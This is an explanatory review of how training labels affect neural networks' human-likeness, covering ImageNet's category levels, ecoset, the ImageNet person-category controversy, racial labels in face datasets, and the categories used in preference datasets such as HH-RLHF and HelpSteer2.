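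Even complete agreement between models wouldn't show that they had found categories that exist independently of people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests more modestly that models may converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. People produced much of that structure by choosing what to photograph, centering the subject and writing the captions, so a vision network and a language model might both learn "dog" because people pay attention to dogs. Testing that explanation would require images that nobody had framed or selected, such as footage from cameras in random places.

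## Do everyday categories make a network group things as people do?

Different networks can group objects in similar ways and still differ from people. One possible cause is that many of them learned from ImageNet, whose categories often differ from the ones people use every day. Several teams have tested this by training networks on more everyday labels, then comparing the results with brain scans and with people's judgements of which objects are alike.

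### The basic level

In 1976, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found that people identify objects fastest and most accurately at a middle level of detail, called the basic level. For example, they recognise an animal as a dog faster than as a mammal or a chihuahua. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, summarise Rosch's explanation that members of a basic-level category look a lot like each other and not much like members of other categories. Mammals vary too much in appearance, and chihuahuas look too much like other dogs. Much of the resemblance within a basic-level category is in the outline. In one experiment, three- and four-month-old infants could tell cats from dogs by their silhouettes.

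ImageNet's classes differ in how specific they are. "Desk" and "printer" are roughly basic-level, but the dog breeds are a level below. Wang and Cottrell later grouped the 1,000 classes under 308 basic-level labels.

### "Dog" instead of 120 breeds

In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) used those 308 labels to train Inception v3, a convolutional network with 23 million weights. They compared it with the standard version, trained on all 1,000 classes.

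People rated the similarity of all 7,140 pairs of 120 pictures on a scale from 0 to 10. The similarities in the standard network explained 38% of the variation in these ratings, and those in the basic-level network explained 57%. The last stage of training mattered most. A network that learned the 1,000 classes first and was then fine-tuned on basic-level labels also reached 57%, while the reverse order gave 41%.

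The basic-level network put the dogs in one tight cluster, while the standard network scattered them over several. The basic-level network also separated natural things from artificial ones, although none of the 308 labels marked that distinction.

However, in an earlier study, a different network trained only on the 1,000 classes accounted for about as much of the variation as the basic-level network did. Changing the network can therefore matter as much as changing the labels.

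Peterson and colleagues also tested how the networks generalise from a few examples. In an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, people saw one Dalmatian with a made-up name, "dax", and then picked out other daxes. They often included other breeds of dog. After seeing three Dalmatians, they included fewer. To imitate this, Peterson and colleagues scored each new picture $q$ by

$$g(q) \propto e^{-n\,d(q,c)}$$

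where $c$ is the average representation of the examples, $d$ is the distance from it, and $n$ is the number of examples. They then scaled the scores so that the best match got 1.

To use invented distances, suppose another Dalmatian is at distance 1 and a poodle at 1.5. The poodle scores $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, after one example and $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22, after three Dalmatians. If a network trained on breeds puts the poodle at distance 4, its score after one example is 0.05. Of the real networks, the standard one barely extended the new word to other breeds, while those with basic-level training extended it much as people do. The narrowing after three examples is weaker evidence, because the researchers built it into the formula through $n$.

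### Starting with broader labels

Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, used ImageNet photographs of 30 basic-level categories, such as "banana" and "van", which belong to ten broader, superordinate categories, such as "fruit" and "vehicle". They trained the same small convolutional network on these photographs with only basic labels, only superordinate labels, or both in either order. They tested the networks on 467 photographs from THINGS, a separate collection of object pictures.

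The table gives a linear probe's accuracy at each level and the correlation between the network's similarities and those in brain scans of people viewing pictures from the same categories.

| Training labels | Accuracy, 10 superordinate categories | Accuracy, 30 basic categories | Correlation with brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 90% | 87% | 0.496 |
| Superordinate only | 93% | 80% | 0.422 |
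| Basic, then superordinate | 94% | 85% | 0.503 |
| Superordinate, then basic | 93% | 86% | 0.538 |

The probe results fit the earlier finding that networks trained on coarse labels still encode much of the finer information. When a network had been trained only on broad labels such as "fruit", a probe could still identify bananas, lemons and the other basic categories 80% of the time.

The networks differed more on altered images. Ahn and colleagues shifted, rotated or blurred the test images, changed their brightness, or added black and white dots. They assigned each image to the category whose average representation was closest. The network that learned superordinate labels first did significantly better than the others on blurred and dotted images, at both levels of category. It often matched one or two of the others on images that were shifted or changed in brightness. Even this network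 lost about half its accuracy under changes that have little effect on people's ability to recognize images.

People mostly identify objects by shape. To test whether networks do the same, the researchers gave objects the surface texture of something else. They measured shape bias as the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. When naming basic categories, the network trained on superordinate labels first had a shape bias of 59%, and the one trained on basic labels first had a shape bias of 55%. The two networks trained on only one kind of label matched texture more often than shape. When naming superordinate categories, all four networks matched texture more often.

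The comparisons with people are less clear. The brain scans came from only three people, and the only significant difference was between superordinate-then-basic training and superordinate training alone. Superordinate-then-basic training also scored higher than training on basic labels, 0.538 against 0.496, but that difference could be due to chance.

Ahn and colleagues also asked 51 online workers to pick the odd one out of three pictures. When just two objects shared a superordinate category, as with a lemon, an orange and a minivan, the three networks trained on superordinate labels matched people's choices about 90% of the time. The network trained only on basic labels matched them 87% of the time, and the best possible score was 92%. When all three objects came from different superordinate categories, training on superordinate labels alone did best, with 63% compared with 59% for basic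 labels alone. When all three came from the same superordinate category, both networks trained in two stages scored 62% and the basic-only network scored 56%, but there were only ten such sets of pictures and the difference wasn't significant.

The benefits may not have come from the meaning of the broad labels. Ahn and colleagues also trained a network first on random superordinate categories, which might put "flute", "lemon" and "lion" together, and then on the usual basic labels. This network did very well too, and was sometimes as robust and as close to the brain scans as the one trained with sensible categories.

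Random labels hurt accuracy in Hong and colleagues' experiments, but those labels split up pictures of the same thing. Ahn and colleagues kept every basic category whole, so the network still had to recognise flutes, lemons and lions to give them all the same label. This may have prepared it to name them separately. Some of the benefit may also come from training in two stages.

The network had about a million weights, compared with about 23 million in a ResNet-50. The statistical tests measured variation between test pictures rather than between repeated training runs. These results need repeating at a larger scale before anyone relies on the exact order of labels.

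### What people call a vehicle

Researchers usually build a broad category by combining narrower ones, so that "vehicle" covers every kind of vehicle equally, but people use the word differently. In *All Vehicles are Cars*, Vreeswijk, van de Sande and colleagues (2012) looked at photographs filed directly under broad WordNet terms in the full ImageNet collection. Most photographs under "vehicle" show cars and buses, and most under "carnivore" show big cats, with few otters or mongooses.

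The researchers trained one classifier on photographs labelled "vehicle" and another on photographs sampled from all the specific classes below it, such as "jeep" and "oxcart". They scored each classifier by average precision, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every correct picture above every incorrect one.

| Category | Training pictures | Score on pictures with the broad label | Score on pictures with specific labels |
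|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Broad label | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Vehicle | Specific labels | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Carnivore | Broad label | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Carnivore | Specific labels | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The 35 pictures that the first classifier ranked highest for "vehicle" all show cars, while the second classifier's top 35 include boats and bicycles. The effect varies from word to word, and for "musical instrument" the two training sets gave almost the same scores. The photographs under a label can also show mostly atypical members of the category. Almost all those under "self-propelled vehicle" show military vehicles, perhaps because few people use the phrase for other vehicles.

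These classifiers predate the general switch to deep networks, but the photographs are more important evidence. The photographs are those that people post online with a word, filtered by search engines and paid annotators, so they are only an approximate guide to what people mean by the word. Someone who posts a picture of an otter would probably caption it "otter", even if they would readily agree that it is a carnivore.

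### A dataset built from everyday nouns

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, made a dataset called ecoset, with over 1.5 million photographs in 565 basic-level categories. To choose the categories, they gave each English noun a score that combined how often it occurs in American film and television subtitles with how concrete people think it is:

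$$\text{score} = 0.5\,\frac{\text{frequency}}{\text{highest frequency}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{concreteness}}{\text{highest concreteness}}$$

"Strawberry", for example, is much more concrete than "hope". The researchers went through the 3,500 highest-scoring nouns by hand. They kept "dog" but removed "terrier", "animal" and names of parts such as "wheel", and they merged "automobile" with "car". These choices avoid several of ImageNet's overlaps, but they depend on judgement because people disagree about which nouns are basic-level. Ecoset includes "man", "woman" and "child", which ImageNet lacks, and only 24% of Ecoset's categories have a direct match in ImageNet.

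The team trained ten copies each of AlexNet and a new network, vNet, on each dataset. They compared the networks with two sets of brain scans, one from five people who saw 1,200 photographs and one from 15 people who saw 92 objects. Because scans are noisy, the researchers measured how much of the predictable part of the similarities between brain responses each network explained. In the final layers, ecoset training raised that share by up to 17 percentage points on the first set of scans and up to 12 on the second. It also improved the match with how people arranged the 92 objects on a screen by similarity, by 6.8 points for AlexNet and 5.7 for vNet. Mehrer and colleagues call the benefits modest.

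The benefits remained when both datasets had 565 categories and the same numbers of images. They were also larger for animals and people than for other objects, even though living things make up a smaller share of ecoset (19%) than of ImageNet (39%). This suggests that the kind of category matters more than the number of examples. But only 12.7% of ecoset's images are also in ImageNet, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the photographs. And when *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compared AlexNets trained on the two datasets, the networks' patterns of similarity between objects looked strikingly alike.

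### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner kept ImageNet's photographs but replaced the labels. They took an existing network's representations of the photographs, found the direction in which these varied most, and split the photographs into two classes at the median along that direction. Splitting along a second direction as well gave four classes, a third gave eight, and so on up to 64. They then trained networks from scratch on these labels.

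Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched brain scans of eight people and neural recordings from two macaques as well as, or better than, a network trained on the usual 1,000. The advantage was clearer on human similarity judgements, measured with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices covering 1,854 objects. A small network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP came closer to people's choices than every existing model tested, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. It was closer than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the objects. A network trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs also beat the 1,000-class network, which was trained on about a million.

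CLIP learned from captions, so classes derived from it might pass on some human knowledge. To check this, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, whether it is small enough to hold, and whether it is found indoors or outdoors. A network trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network on the brain scans and beat it on similarity judgements, though it did slightly worse than the one trained on CLIP's classes. Coarse classes weren't enough on their own, since a network trained on classes based on raw pixel values matched the brain less well than an untrained network.

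Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different designs, tasks and training data share a set of dimensions, and that these are the ones that best match the brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly changes its similarity to brain scans. This may explain why so few classes are enough for the brain comparisons, since eight sensible classes might produce most of these dimensions.

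A network can group objects more as people do while becoming worse at telling them apart. The odd-one-out choices are mostly between different kinds of object, such as a gorilla, an engine and asparagus, so they favour a network that separates broad groups. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that recognising finer categories requires further learning. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, coarser labels made networks much worse at recognising ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

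### Labels compared with scale, data and objective

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested broad and fine similarity separately. They asked 473 people to pick the odd one out of three pictures, using three kinds of set: pictures from three different categories, all from one category, or two from one category and one from another. The table shows how often models made the same choice as most people, using figures from the study's 2024 preprint. Guessing would give 33%. All the models are vision transformers, in small (S), base (B) or large (L) sizes.

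| Model | Training | Different categories | Same category | Two and one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| DINOv1 (B) | ImageNet pictures, no labels | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 (B) | Larger collection, no labels | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| SigLIP (B) | Captions | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
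| Agreement between people | | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

Networks trained on ImageNet labels are very good at picking out which two of three pictures belong to the same class, but when all three pictures come from different classes, the networks do barely better than chance. Neural collapse, which spaces all the classes equally far apart, would have this effect.

The training objective makes a large difference. ViT-B, trained with labels, and DINOv1, trained without them, have the same architecture and learned from the same pictures, but DINOv1 scores 16 points higher on different categories. A larger version of the labelled network scored about 5 points lower. DINOv2, which differs from DINOv1 in both data and training method, scores 5 points higher than DINOv1 on different categories and 5 points lower within a category.

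The preprint also compares ecoset with ImageNet in four older convolutional networks. On sets with pictures from different categories, ecoset changed the score by −1.5 to +9.8 points, an average gain of about 4, so everyday labels had a smaller effect than the change of objective. The preprint concludes that ecoset networks match people less well in most settings, and suggests this is because ecoset has fewer classes. But ecoset was ahead in six of the twelve comparisons. Its worst result was with ResNet-50 on sets with two pictures from one category, where it scored 63.9% and ImageNet scored 91.9%. Those sets used ImageNet's own pictures and classes, which probably favoured networks trained on them. Mehta and Bonner's results also count against the idea that more classes help, at least for broad similarity.

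Earlier work found a similar result for scale. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that size and architecture had essentially no effect on how closely networks matched people's similarity judgements, while training data and objective had much larger effects. Size may matter for other tasks, though. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested how well 86 representations predicted the choices people made while learning a new task, and found that larger models predicted them better.

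Human judgements can also supply the missing structure without a new set of categories. In the 2025 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted the representations of a large SigLIP model to fit people's odd-one-out choices. They used this model to pick the odd one out in ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures, then fine-tuned other models to give the same answers. ViT-B's score on different categories rose from 36.1% to 67.7%. This is higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because the model only has to match the majority's choice, which individuals often don't. Copying SigLIP's similarities without the human adjustment still raised ViT-B's score to 56.2%, so the human judgements account for about 12 of the 32 points gained.

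The fine-tuned models were also more useful. Every model improved on a test that trains a classifier to recognise dogs from some breeds and then tests it on other breeds. In the original ViT-B, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours and textures, but after fine-tuning they were closer to other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that people's groupings may vary between individuals and cultures, so the result depends partly on whose judgements a developer collects.

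## What happens when the categories describe people?

ImageNet's list of 1,000 categories has only three for people: "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player". The full collection had 2,832 categories for people, with about 1.2 million photographs. The builders took them from WordNet, as they did for dogs and furniture, and WordNet includes insults and outdated terms. In 2009 they removed every category whose definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many slurs had no such warning and stayed in.

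Few people noticed until September 2019, when Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen published the essay *Excavating AI*. They found a photo of a woman asleep on an aeroplane labelled "snob" and one of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser". The categories also included "debtor", "assistant professor" and "associate professor", although a photo of someone's face doesn't show their academic rank.

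The essay came with a public demonstration, ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photograph, a program found the face, and a classifier trained only on the person categories labeled it. Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, reports being called a nobody and a psycholinguist. According to Newcomb (2019), in *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I. See For Yourself*, people with darker skin posted results such as "wrongdoer, offender". People tend to share the most striking results, so these posts don't show how often the classifier gave such labels or how much the rate differed between groups.

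### From 2,832 categories to 158

ImageNet's own team had started reviewing the person categories a year earlier, and had disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team filtered the list. Twelve graduate students first flagged every category that was offensive in itself or that, like a religion, could offend if misapplied. Online workers then rated how easily they could form a mental image of each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team recommended using only categories that scored 4 or more.

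| Decision | Categories | Photographs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 | various slurs, "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" |
| Too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | "demographer", "vegetarian" |
| Kept | 158 | 133,697 | "beekeeper", "gymnast" |

The second test doesn't quite measure what matters for a vision dataset. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, probably because people who have a daughter can easily picture her, but nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is somebody's daughter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that the 158 remaining categories included "friend" and "stranger", and that every photograph under "rapper" showed a Black man. They also found that 25,593 images from the old version's person categories were still in the collection under other labels.

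The filtered version came out in 2021, and few developers seem to have switched to it. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 networks in a popular library of vision models pretrained on the full collection. Only one had used the filtered version, although 20 were newer than that version. The ImageNet team has said that researchers rarely use the pictures of people, which is true of the many who work only with the 1,000 categories. But anyone who pretrains on the unfiltered collection uses them, perhaps without knowing it. Hong and colleagues' finest set of labels had 21,843 classes, the same number as Google's unfiltered copy, so their networks probably learned the person categories too. Fine-tuning usually replaces the old class vectors, so such a network can no longer output the label "snob", but it may keep features it learned from the pictures of people.

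### What a classifier learns when the label isn't visible

Classifiers can separate even ImageNet's duplicate classes by using quirks of the photographs. When a label describes something that isn't visible, a classifier can only learn whatever clothing, setting or group membership is associated with that label in the data.

Yang and colleagues found, for example, that the photographs in the category "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costumes, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, and annotators agree most readily on those pictures.

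Suppose a classifier has to separate "Bahamian" from an equally large class of other people, and that the costume appears in 70% of the first class and 1% of the second. (These numbers are invented.) With no cue at all, the classifier's loss would be 0.69, as with the laptops and notebooks. If it uses the costume, the probability of "Bahamian" should be

$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.01} \approx 0.99 \quad \text{with the costume,} \qquad \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.99} \approx 0.23 \quad \text{without it.}$$

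The average loss falls to 0.38, and the classifier gets about 85% of the photographs right. It would score the same on new photographs from the same searches, so that test would not reveal a problem. But it would misclassify nearly every Bahamian in Nassau on an ordinary weekday, when hardly anyone is in costume. It would also label a tourist who tried on the costume as Bahamian, with 99% confidence.

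Debtors have no distinctive appearance, so a classifier trained to label people as "debtor" might rely on shabby clothes, a worried expression or skin colour, depending on which photographs the search engine returned and which the annotators accepted.

A model's high accuracy on a category is poor evidence that the category is visible in a person. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on 143 of the person categories that had passed the first filter, where guessing would be right 0.7% of the time. The network's accuracy was 63.8% on categories that people found easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest, so it found usable cues even for categories that are hard to picture. It reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of those photographs showed ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell apart from pictures of living people.

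### Racial categories in face datasets

Unlike debt, race is something people judge from faces all the time, but the rules they use vary between people and between datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) compared four face datasets that researchers use to test systems for fairness: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have roughly the same categories, which Khan and Fu call Black, White, Asian and South Asian. In most such datasets, annotators assign the category by looking at the picture, without asking the person in it.

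Khan and Fu trained a separate ResNet-50 on each dataset, reasoning that a classifier would learn whatever rules the annotators followed. Each classifier matched the labels on 81% to 93% of new faces from its own dataset, but on only 72% to 81% of faces from the other three. Each category has a common core across the datasets but differs in borderline cases.

They then gave the same faces to all four classifiers and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Averaged over the four datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. In the two datasets that have many pictures of each person, the classifiers repeatedly disagreed about certain people and almost always agreed about others.

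To find out who those people might be, Khan and Fu collected photographs of two ethnic groups from each of four regions.

| Region's usual category | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| White | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| Black | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Asian | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

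These scores are for the four classifiers jointly, so they show which groups all the datasets treat as typical, not how the datasets differ. Khan and Fu suspect that the high agreement on "Black" comes from a narrow selection of faces. Most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so datasets drawn largely from the United States would include many faces like the Gambian ones and few like the Ethiopian ones. Each group has only 27 to 49 faces, but the gaps within each pair are large.

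Khan and Fu tried to find out whether the datasets follow different rules or just contain different faces. They split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. On average, the three classifiers from one dataset agreed with each other slightly more than the four classifiers from different datasets did, even though each had seen only a third as many faces. On FairFace's pictures, for example, the average was 0.60 against 0.55. LAOFIW was an exception, with less agreement among its thirds. Khan and Fu conclude that the rules conflict, meaning that one dataset's annotators would call a face Asian and another's would call it South Asian. This is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because thirds of one dataset also share its selection of faces, and so its gaps, which would raise their agreement too.

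### Do the categories record groups or create them?

Crawford and Paglen argue that naming a category makes it seem like a real and separate thing. They therefore think that deleting slurs or adding more varied faces can't fix a dataset that sorts people by appearance.

This view comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who explained it in *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006). His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and patients at first reported two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17. Clinics, conferences and talk shows had taught people what the condition was like, patients came to experience themselves that way, and psychiatrists then revised the diagnosis to fit the patients. Hacking calls this the looping effect. He claims that multiple personality had become a way to be a person by 1985, though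 it had not been one in 1955.

Looping supports the critics less directly than it might seem to. Hacking says it doesn't undermine the objectivity of research on people. Looping also requires people who know about the label or institutions that act on it. The woman asleep on the aeroplane presumably never learned that she had been labelled a "snob", so the label can't have changed how she lived. The critics' case is therefore strongest when an institution uses the categories. Crawford and Paglen give the example of apartheid South Africa, where the government sorted everyone into four racial groups by "appearance and general acceptance or repute" and reclassified some people several times. Those groups had consequences because the state enforced them. A face classifier used to choose which advertisements or job offers people see could have similar effects on a smaller scale, and the people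 affected might never find out.

Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, objects that Hacking moves too quickly from "classification changes people" to "the category is unstable". A diagnosis of depression changes how someone lives, but psychiatrists have to revise the definition only if many patients change in the same way. Some categories also stay useful for prediction no matter how people react to them. The objection is strong for Down syndrome, which has a definite genetic cause. It is much weaker for racial categories, because the traditional groups overlap heavily in their genetics, according to research that Khan and Fu cite.

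The stronger defence of racial categories is that being treated as Black affects someone's life whether or not the category is biological. A face recognition system may also fail more often on people whom others see as Black, and nobody can calculate that error rate without knowing who is in the group. With the chest x-rays, too, the average score looked fine until a radiologist labelled which patients had a drain. Yang and colleagues argue that studying the effects of demographic bias in ImageNet would be impossible without good demographic labels. They grouped skin colour into light, medium and dark, based on a dermatological scale. They also rejected annotators who did badly on pictures with known answers, and required at least two people to agree on each label.

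An audit with coarse categories may miss the failures it is meant to find. A dataset with equal numbers of Black, White, Asian and South Asian faces could contain almost no Ethiopians, and a system that failed on Ethiopians would pass. Khan and Fu had to collect faces under the label "Ethiopian" to show this risk, so their result is a good argument against relying on four broad categories, but not against using categories in tests at all.

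Both sides have a point, largely because they are worried about different uses. An auditor who labels a test set to compare error rates doesn't need to build a system that assigns race to strangers. Yang and colleagues kept their annotations private and planned a tool that would let researchers rebalance the photographs without seeing each person's label. Luccioni and Crawford, who object to labelling identity from photographs, speak well of Casual Conversations, a dataset whose participants consented, were paid and stated their own age and gender. Asking people is clearly better for learning who they are, but it's less useful for testing discrimination based on how others see them. An auditor studying that still needs someone else's judgement.

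### A wrong label and a contested category

Some errors in the person categories are like ImageNet's mislabelled ferrets. An ancient vase filed under "a person who lived in ancient times" is mislabelled, and anyone who reads the definition can correct it. "Debtor" also has a clear meaning, and bank records could show whether it applied to someone. The mistake was asking annotators to judge it from a photograph.

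Two people can look at an Ethiopian woman's face, know where her family comes from, and still disagree about whether she is "Black". They disagree about what the word covers, so more photographs or genetic evidence won't settle the question. Dataset builders usually handle disagreement by taking a majority vote. This works well when a definition determines the answer and most annotators have read it. When annotators disagree about the definition itself, the vote records which rule was more common among them, and a different group could produce a different label without anyone having made a mistake. A classifier learns from both kinds of label in the same way. Annotators who disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is "harmful" may likewise be applying different rules.

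## What categories do preference datasets impose, and what do they measure?

The annotators who labelled HH-RLHF, one of the best-known preference datasets, from the AI company Anthropic, had no written definition of "harmful". Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they mostly let annotators use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, because they wanted to test training methods rather than settle the definitions.

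The annotators were online workers who chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The "harmless" response in each of these pairs is therefore the one they didn't pick. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data.

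HH-RLHF has no separate category for honesty. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful", which made honesty part of "helpful", but they didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

### Four lists of categories

Three later datasets divide up quality differently. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The paper includes the guidelines, which describe every level of every attribute and also include a safe-or-unsafe rating. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) chose four aspects and had GPT-4 score four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts on each aspect. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) has separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pairs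 of responses.

| Dataset | Categories | Who judged | Form of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, harmless | Online workers | Better of two responses, under one heading |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 | Score from 1 to 5 for each aspect |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Paid annotators | Score from 0 to 4 for each attribute |
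| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness, types of harm | Human annotators | Better of two responses, under each heading |

The same word can mean different things in different datasets. In UltraFeedback, "honesty" means that a model knows what it doesn't know and expresses uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses UltraFeedback's aspects and instructs the judge to check whether a text's confidence matches its correctness, and to look for phrases such as "I guess". A confident mistake counts against honesty under this definition, even if nobody meant to deceive.

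Other developers reuse UltraFeedback's categories. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), GPT-4o rated the 270,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 preference mixture on the same four aspects. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) averages UltraFeedback's four ratings and calls the result "helpfulness", so its helpfulness score includes honesty and truthfulness.

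### What a single winner leaves out

Suppose someone asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. Response A explains how to pick the lock. Response B suggests asking the owner or calling a locksmith. On a scale from 0 to 4, A gets 4 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while B gets 2 and 4. (The scores are invented.)

If an annotator has to choose between a more helpful response and a safer one, they must decide how much risk the extra help is worth, and the dataset records only their choice, without the reason for it.

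Averaging the two scores gives 3 for both responses. A third response that scored 3 on each category would also average 3, so three quite different answers are rated equally good. Weighting helpfulness at 0.6 and harmlessness at 0.4 breaks the tie, giving A 3.2 and B 2.8, but someone has to choose the weights.

A developer can also make this choice without noticing. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that about 73% of HH-RLHF comes from the helpfulness task. If pairs like A and B appeared under both headings in those proportions, A would win 73% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest when A's score was one point higher than B's. That margin would come from how many comparisons the company happened to collect under each heading, rather than from a decision about how much to favor helpfulness.

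The real HH-RLHF avoids some of this because its two tasks produced different conversations. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of labels do conflict. But models trained on both did well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mix.

This is probably because the subject of a conversation shows which rule applies. Chehbouni and colleagues found cooking, history and holidays in the helpful portion, and slurs and crime in the harmless portion. A reward model can often predict from the prompt which portion a conversation belongs to, even without a label.

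### Do the categories pick different winners?

If two categories always favour the same response, they produce the same partition. Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 come close to this. The table shows each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and in its 2023 predecessor. The last column shows how well HelpSteer2's annotators agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

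| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, first HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that correctness alone accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness. In the first dataset, the four attributes other than helpfulness together accounted for 73%, according to *HelpSteer* (2023).

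Some of the overlap comes from the guidelines. A response gets full marks for correctness only if it includes everything the prompt asked for, which is also most of what makes a response helpful. The correlations also depend on which responses were rated. The models that wrote HelpSteer2's responses were stronger than those used for HelpSteer, and nearly everything they wrote was coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. Wang and colleagues think this is why coherence predicts helpfulness less well in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, and why factual accuracy predicts it better.

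UltraFeedback's aspects also overlap heavily. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 for three pairs of objectives, using scores for a reference model's answers rather than GPT-4's original ratings. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024), which tries to learn separate rewards for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, finds honesty and truthfulness hard to tell apart. This makes sense because a judge must decide whether an answer is true before deciding whether its confidence is justified.

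*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) works out what such correlations do to a reward model. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of two attributes, such as truthfulness and instruction-following:

$$r = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

A pair of responses is most informative about $\alpha$ when one response is better on $z_1$ and the other is better on $z_2$. If the attributes follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is

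$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

If truthfulness and instruction-following are uncorrelated, the more truthful answer follows the instructions less well in half of all pairs. With a correlation of 0.9, this happens in only 14% of pairs, so a few odd labels among them can greatly change the estimate of $\alpha$. The reward model could predict nearly all the labels correctly and still be badly wrong about an answer that is truthful but ignores the instructions.

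High correlations also don't guarantee that training will improve both attributes. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, every model trained on UltraFeedback objectives scored lower on truthfulness than its starting model. Both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 when the researchers changed how the models generated text, so some of the drop may come from the scoring reward model's bias against repetition.

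*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) compared all four datasets by training models on one objective and then another. UltraFeedback's instruction-following and honesty objectives supported each other, while switching between HH-RLHF's two categories partly undid the earlier training. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness was the stronger objective and stayed stable.

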